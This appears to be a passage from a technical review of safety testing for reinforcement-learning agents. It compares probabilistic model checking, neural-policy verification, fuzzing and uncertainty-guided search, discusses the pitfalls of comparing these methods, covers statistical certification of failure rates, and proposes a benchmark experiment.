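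The number of states also grows quickly. In the bridge model, each additional bridge would multiply the possible combinations of ratings by ten. If a tester of the parking agent divided the car park into 4,800 cells, the heading into 72 steps and the speed into ten, one parking layout would have about 3.5 million states, somewhat more than the skiing game. But there are more than ten million layouts, and checking them all at 127 minutes each would take over 2,000 years. A tester could use an uncertainty score to choose a few layouts for model checking, but the proof would cover only those layouts.

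Dividing a continuous space into cells also loses detail. With cells half a metre wide, a car that passes an obstacle at 0.3 m and one that passes at 0.5 m may fall in the same cell, even if the requirement depends on that difference. Both COOL-MC and importance-driven testing need discrete states, discrete actions and policies without memory.

Stochastic policies are another difficulty. Importance-driven testing handles only deterministic ones. The original COOL-MC replaced a stochastic policy with one that always takes the most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead includes every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability. If the policy moves up 30% of the time, and moving up leads to a certain state 20% of the time, that transition gets a probability of 0.06.

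Checking only the most probable actions can give a completely wrong result. In a game in which the player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects, the probability of a collision was 0 for the most probable actions and 1 for the stochastic policy. The requirement had no time limit, so even a tiny chance of a bad action at each step could eventually make a collision certain. Such a small chance may hardly affect the policy's entropy. But checking the stochastic policy exactly increased the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In another game, the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, although both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84.

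### Verifying neural policies

Some verification methods analyse the neural network itself instead of querying it one state at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) divides the field into methods that check single decisions and methods that check whole episodes.

Methods for verifying single decisions are the most mature. For example, a tester may want to prove that a robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise up to a certain limit. The proof requires the network but no model of the environment. It does not extend to whole episodes, because a policy can pass the check at every step and still fail through a series of small errors.

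Some of these methods map the whole region in which the policy chooses an unsafe action. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds. On Lunar Lander, three approximate methods took between 12 and 85 seconds and covered about 75% of the region. A tester can use an approximate map to decide where to look, but the policy may also act unsafely outside the mapped area.

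*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction, which checks whole episodes. It groups together states for which the same simple statements are true, such as "the car is less than a metre from the wall" and "the car is moving faster than walking pace". For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy could take the agent from some state in the first group to some state in the second. If no chain of such steps leads from the starting group to a failure, the policy is safe.

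The reverse does not hold, because a chain between groups may not correspond to any real episode. For example, the car may enter a group at one state, while the policy takes the dangerous action only at another state in the same group. At first the tester also had to supply the statements by hand, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised as a lot of extra work.

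*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates this step. The paper's tool starts with no statements. When it finds a chain that leads to a failure, it looks for a real episode that follows the same chain. If the policy makes a different decision along the way, the tool adds statements that separate the state where this happened from the others and tries again. Each check involves only one decision by the network. Other approaches check the whole episode at once and need one copy of the network for every step.

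In the experiments, this was the only approach that proved any policies safe. A general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, was sometimes better at finding unsafe episodes, so the best tool for proving safety may not be the best for finding failures. The 2023 implementation requires a feed-forward network with ReLU activations and states made up of bounded integers. Each proof covers only one set of starting states.

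Research in 2026 has extended these methods, but their main limits remain. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a way to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure in cases where existing probabilistic model checkers were ineffective. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) describes an earlier method for continuous states and stochastic policies, which groups states into geometric regions and bounds the probability of each action within a region. But Gross and Spieker note that such methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

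COOL-MC has no such limit on network size because it only queries the policy, but the environment still has to be small. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a medical benchmark whose model is small enough to check exactly.

Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck for checking whole episodes and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for it. Most methods still assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated. Policies with memory remain difficult to verify, and verifying transformers, the type of network used in many large robot models, is an open problem.

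### When the tester has only a simulator

Model checking therefore cannot be used on many agents. A driving simulator can produce the next camera image, but it does not list all possible images with their probabilities. The tester can only run the agent and observe what happens. Uncertainty-guided search works in this situation, as do fuzzing and learned failure predictors.

If the tester also has too few past failures to train a predictor, gets no guidance from rewards, and does not know which configurations are hard, the only options left may be to follow the agent's uncertainty or to spread tests out.

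Testers can also look for important states without a model. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) define a boundary state as one where the agent can still avoid failure, but at least one action may lead to a state where failure is certain. To find boundary states, they use a program that tries actions in the simulator and backtracks whenever it reaches a failure. They then start the agent at or near these states.

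In a random environment, the program has to repeat each action to find its possible outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 10%, it takes 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of finding it. These repetitions add up quickly, and the method also requires that there be few enough actions to try each one. Tappler and colleagues applied it to agents that play Super Mario Bros. For a robot with continuous movements, computing the agent's uncertainty would be much easier.

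Uncertainty-guided search can't prove that an agent is safe. Even if the agent passes in its 50 most uncertain configurations, it may be confidently wrong in others. In the lava grid, 33 queries were enough to classify the other 163 states because the model specified the result of every possible action. Without a model, 33 passing tests would prove nothing about those states, even if the tests were well chosen.

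## What a fair comparison requires and what a result shows

Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty-guided search, fuzzing and model checking on different agents, with different budgets and different rules for counting failures. Some of these choices can reverse the ranking of two methods, even on the same agent.

### Runs, hours and preparation

Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs but did not limit the computing time between runs. Limiting only the number of runs makes sense for tests on a physical robot, where each run needs equipment and supervision, but in a simulator it can hide very large differences in total time. On DonkeyCar, ranking fresh candidates and running the top 50 took 25 to 30 minutes. Hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours for its 50 tests because it kept failing to construct valid roads close to the known failures.

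If a method's hit rate h stays constant, the number of failures it finds in a total time T is about

h(T − T₀) / (c + o)

where T₀ is the preparation time, c is the simulator time per test, and o is the time needed to choose each test.

Training DreamTest's ten world models one after another takes about ten hours on DonkeyCar. Choosing and running each test then takes about 33 seconds, and the first 50 tests reveal 12.2 new failures. Random testing found at most 0.7 in 50 tests. At that rate it would find about 16 failures in the same ten and a half hours, so it could beat DreamTest if the tester ran only one 50-test search. But the tester can reuse the trained models, and if the next 50 tests went as well as the first, DreamTest would be ahead after 11 hours.

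Preparation also includes the runs that fill a fuzzer's seed pool and the time spent tuning. Xu and colleagues allowed 60 tuning trials for each surrogate. If every trial trained a full world model for the parking task, tuning would take 20 hours, six times as long as training the final ensemble.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the time budget. Kang and colleagues measured the area under each method's curve of failures found over time, which is larger if the failures come early. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had found slightly fewer failures than random testing after 12 hours but had a larger area (54,275 against 48,439). It must have been ahead for part of that time, so a shorter experiment could have ranked it above random testing.

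### Outdated outcomes

Outdated outcomes in a training log can make a surrogate's predictions less accurate, and researchers often evaluate the surrogate on the same log. Xu and colleagues re-ran the parking log and most of the humanoid and DonkeyCar logs with the finished agents.

| Task | Configurations re-run | Outcomes that changed | Recorded failures that now passed | Failure rate before and after |
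|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 of about 118 (60%) | 2.6%, 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 of about 745 (59%) | 7.0%, 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 of about 595 (38%) | 11.5%, 12.8% |

(The approximate numbers of recorded failures follow from the failure rates.)

Failures are so rare that a change in 2% of outcomes affected most of the recorded failures in the parking task. Most of the changes in that task were from failure to pass, as one would expect if the agent had improved. On the other two tasks, about as many outcomes changed from pass to failure as from failure to pass, so randomness in the simulators probably explains much of the difference. Re-running each configuration once does not solve this problem, because the next run may give a different result again.

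Outdated outcomes can also distort the measures used to compare surrogates. With the new parking outcomes, DreamTest's area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.156 to 0.120, but the area for a random ranking fell by almost half, from 0.026 to 0.014. DreamTest therefore improved relative to chance, from 6 times the random ranking's area to almost 9 times. It ranked first with both sets of outcomes.

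### Replayed failures

A search that starts from known failures may return those same failures, as DreamTest's genetic search mostly did on DonkeyCar. That search found three times as many failures as ranking fresh candidates did when exact copies of the known failures were counted, but only a third as many when they were excluded.

Replays are useful for checking whether the finished agent still fails where it failed before, but they don't reveal new failures. Removing exact copies is also a weak filter. Xu and colleagues treated two configurations as the same only if every setting matched after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny change to the car's initial position was enough for an old failure to count as new.

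### Failures that no agent could avoid

Kang and colleagues use a second policy to filter out impossible configurations, but this can also discard real failures. Their second policies for MountainCar and BipedalWalker never failed in random testing, but the one for CARLA failed in 2.5% of configurations, compared with 7.2% for the tested agent. If the tested agent also failed in all of the configurations where the second policy failed, the filter would discard about a third of the agent's failures, including any that a better driver could have avoided. The loss could be greater for a guided search, which looks for hard configurations.

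Using several policies reduces this loss, because one success is enough to show that a test is solvable. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* also fixes the simulator's random events in each test, so that all policies face the same conditions. Otherwise, one policy might pass only because it was luckier than another.

Another approach, from Eniser, Gros and colleagues' *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, needs no second policy. It compares the agent's behaviour on easier and harder versions of the same situation. Suppose the parking agent crashes in a layout with five parked cars. The tester adds a sixth car and runs the agent again. If the agent now parks safely, the same route would also have worked with five cars, so the first crash was avoidable.

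In a simulated highway task, Eniser and colleagues could compare this check with an exact one. With the random events fixed, this check confirmed an average of 71.2 avoidable failures, and the exact check found 79.8. On Lunar Lander, they used a search to show that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable. Many of these tests started from states reached by random actions, so the lander may already have been unable to avoid failure when the agent took over.

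The check can show that a failure was avoidable, but if the agent fails on every harder version too, the original failure may still have been avoidable. The check can also take many runs, since Eniser and colleagues try up to 500 harder versions of each failure. Checking 14 failures could take 7,000 runs, in a comparison that allowed only 50 for the search.

A tester with a model of the environment can get an exact answer. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever happens by chance. A fault is a decision that takes the agent from a safe state to one that may be unsafe. For the car that hits a wall, the fault is the decision not to brake at the last moment when braking would have prevented the crash. Jain and colleagues searched backwards along each failed run and found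 at least one fault in 86% of them, almost always exactly one.

### Unique failures that look alike

Kang and colleagues count two failures as distinct if they differ in either the initial configuration or the agent's path. With continuous settings, almost every failure is then unique. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz's 11,945 unique failures formed only 13 groups of similar behaviour, fewer than those from random testing. In CARLA, the two ways of counting give almost opposite rankings:

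| Method | Unique failures | Groups of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 157 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 8.4 |

Several of these averages vary a lot between repetitions, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, a developer who wants to fix a variety of weaknesses might learn more from G-Model's 188 failures than from MDPFuzz's 291.

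The number of groups also depends on how finely the tester divides the failures. Xu and colleagues therefore tried every number of clusters from 2 to 40 and used the same clusters for all methods. In the ranking of fresh DonkeyCar candidates, several rival surrogates covered more clusters than DreamTest when the clusters were few and large, but DreamTest covered more when they were many and small, so reporting only one number of clusters could have made either look better.

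Even the same clusters can group failures by the wrong feature. Xu and colleagues pad shorter runs with zeros so that all runs have the same length. If a car leaves the road in the same way in two runs, but early in one and late in the other, the runs may then look very different.

### A hit rate is not a failure rate

DreamTest's best parking search had a hit rate of 29%, but the agent's failure rate on re-run configurations was 1.4%. The search found failures about 20 times as often because it chose configurations in which failure was likely. A hit rate depends on both the search and the agent, so a better search would raise it even if the agent stayed the same.

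A failure rate applies only to the source of the configurations used to measure it. The DonkeyCar agent failed in 12.8% of re-run configurations from its training log, so 50 similar tests should have produced about six failures. Random testing found fewer than one, probably because the random generator produced easier roads than those in the log.

Failure counts from guided searches are also unreliable for comparing agents. When Kang and colleagues tested a BipedalWalker agent they had retrained on failures found by CureFuzz, QDFuzz found 58% fewer failures than before retraining, while random testing found 48% more. In another version, retrained on failures found by QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 42% fewer failures, but the agent's failures on a fixed set of 1,000 random configurations rose from about 16 to 19. That increase is too small to mean much, but the fixed test gave no evidence that the agent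 had become more reliable.

### Certified rates from random episodes

Random tests can support a statement about the failure rate, even if they find few failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, published in October, use them to certify agents whose internal workings the tester cannot see. They run 10,000 independent episodes and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method. If k of N episodes fail, the limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

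Σⱼ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(N−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of N, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If no episode fails, the equation becomes (1 − p)^N = δ, which gives the same limit as before, about 3/N at 95% confidence. If 50 random episodes all pass, the limit is about 6%.

GS and colleagues certify an agent if the 90% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. This takes 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail. They suggest adding episodes gradually as long as certification still seems possible, but the formula assumes that the tester fixes the number in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% has a 10% chance of passing after 45 episodes. If the tester continues to 77 and checks again, the total chance of passing rises to 14.5%, and more checks would raise it further.

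One agent, a simulated walking robot trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, failed in 0.81% of 10,000 episodes. The upper limit on its failure rate was 1.04%, which is slightly higher than a single test would require because the limit has to hold across nine noise levels at once.

A certificate depends on the test conditions. An agent that had to reach a target while avoiding hazards failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, but in 38.9% with a small amount of noise in its observations. A certificate also depends on the definition of failure. The oracle allowed a total safety cost of 100 per episode, although the penalised agents had been trained with a limit of 25. For the walking robot under small disturbances, lowering the oracle's limit to 25 would raise the average upper limit on the failure rate from 3% to 80%.

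### Reweighting guided tests

Guided tests don't give a 3/n bound, because the tester does not choose them at random. The tester can correct for this only if they know how likely the search was to select each configuration.

The correction weights each test by its probability under the random generator divided by its probability under the guided search. Suppose an agent is uncertain in 5% of configurations and confident in the rest. The tester runs 100 tests chosen at random from each group.

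| Group | Share of all configurations | Tests | Failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 5% | 100 | 10 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Confident | 95% | 100 | 1 | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 |

The hit rate is 11/200, or 5.5%. The reweighted estimate of the failure rate is

(10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 200 = 1.45%

The single confident failure contributes almost twice as much to the estimate as the ten uncertain ones together. Without it the estimate would be 0.5%, and with a second confident failure it would be 2.4%.

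In this example, the guided tests are better for finding failures but worse for measuring how often they occur. If the true rates match the table, 200 guided tests would find about 11 failures and 200 random tests about three, but the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be 0.96 percentage points for the guided tests and 0.85 for the random ones. If all 200 tests passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.8% for guided tests and 1.5% for random ones.

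If the search always takes the top 50 configurations, reweighting cannot correct the failure rate, because the other configurations have no chance of selection. A tester who wants to find failures and also estimate how often they occur should set aside some random tests, or at least give every configuration a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### An experiment with known answers

No published study appears to run uncertainty-guided search, fuzzing and model checking on the same agents under the same budget. Kang and colleagues compare fuzzers with random testing but do not use a model checker. Pranger and colleagues have a model, but compare their importance ranking only with random choices.

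Jain and colleagues come closest to having what a fair comparison requires: explicit models, trained neural policies, a fuzzer, and an exact search for avoidable failures. When an action has several possible outcomes, their fuzzer favours the one that seems closest to danger, and it finds many more failures than choosing outcomes at random. A small change would make it favour the outcome in which the agent is least sure of its next action. They trained their new agents with Q-learning, so the action values needed to measure this uncertainty are already available.

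A full comparison could work as follows:

1. **Agents.** Train several agents in each of a few environments small enough for exact analysis, such as the drone model with 25,517 states. Stop training at different points, so that failure rates range from about 10% to below 0.1%. Exclude some starting states from training, to create known gaps in the agents' experience.
2. **Ground truth.** Use a model checker to compute each agent's failure probability from every starting state, along with the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. The difference is the avoidable part. The simulator must draw its events from the same model.
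3. **Search methods.** Compare random testing, ranking by action margin, ranking by the disagreement of a value ensemble, and MDPFuzz without coverage guidance. Add a version of that fuzzer that selects seeds by action margin instead of sensitivity.
4. **Budgets.** Give each method 50, 500 and 5,000 runs, and record preparation and selection time separately. Researchers can then calculate the results for simulators that need 0.1, 1 or 30 seconds per run.
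5. **Scoring.** Add up the avoidable failure probabilities of the distinct starting states that each method selects. This removes luck in individual runs from the comparison and gives no credit for impossible tests or repeats. Also count the distinct faults, which would show how varied the failures are without any clustering.

The model checker's running time would show when testing is worthwhile. If the checker can check every starting state in a minute, a search that takes an hour has no practical advantage in that environment, although searching may still be the only option where no model exists.

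Researchers could use the same data to test the hypothesis behind uncertainty-guided search directly, by looking up how unsure the agent was when it made the fatal decision at each fault. If most faults occur where the agent is confident, no budget rule or choice of fuzzer would make its uncertainty a good guide. If they occur mainly in the states excluded from training, and ensemble disagreement flags those states while the action margin does not, then the action margin is the problem and the ensemble may be worth its training time. The result might not hold for agents that steer by camera, whose environments are too large for this kind of check.
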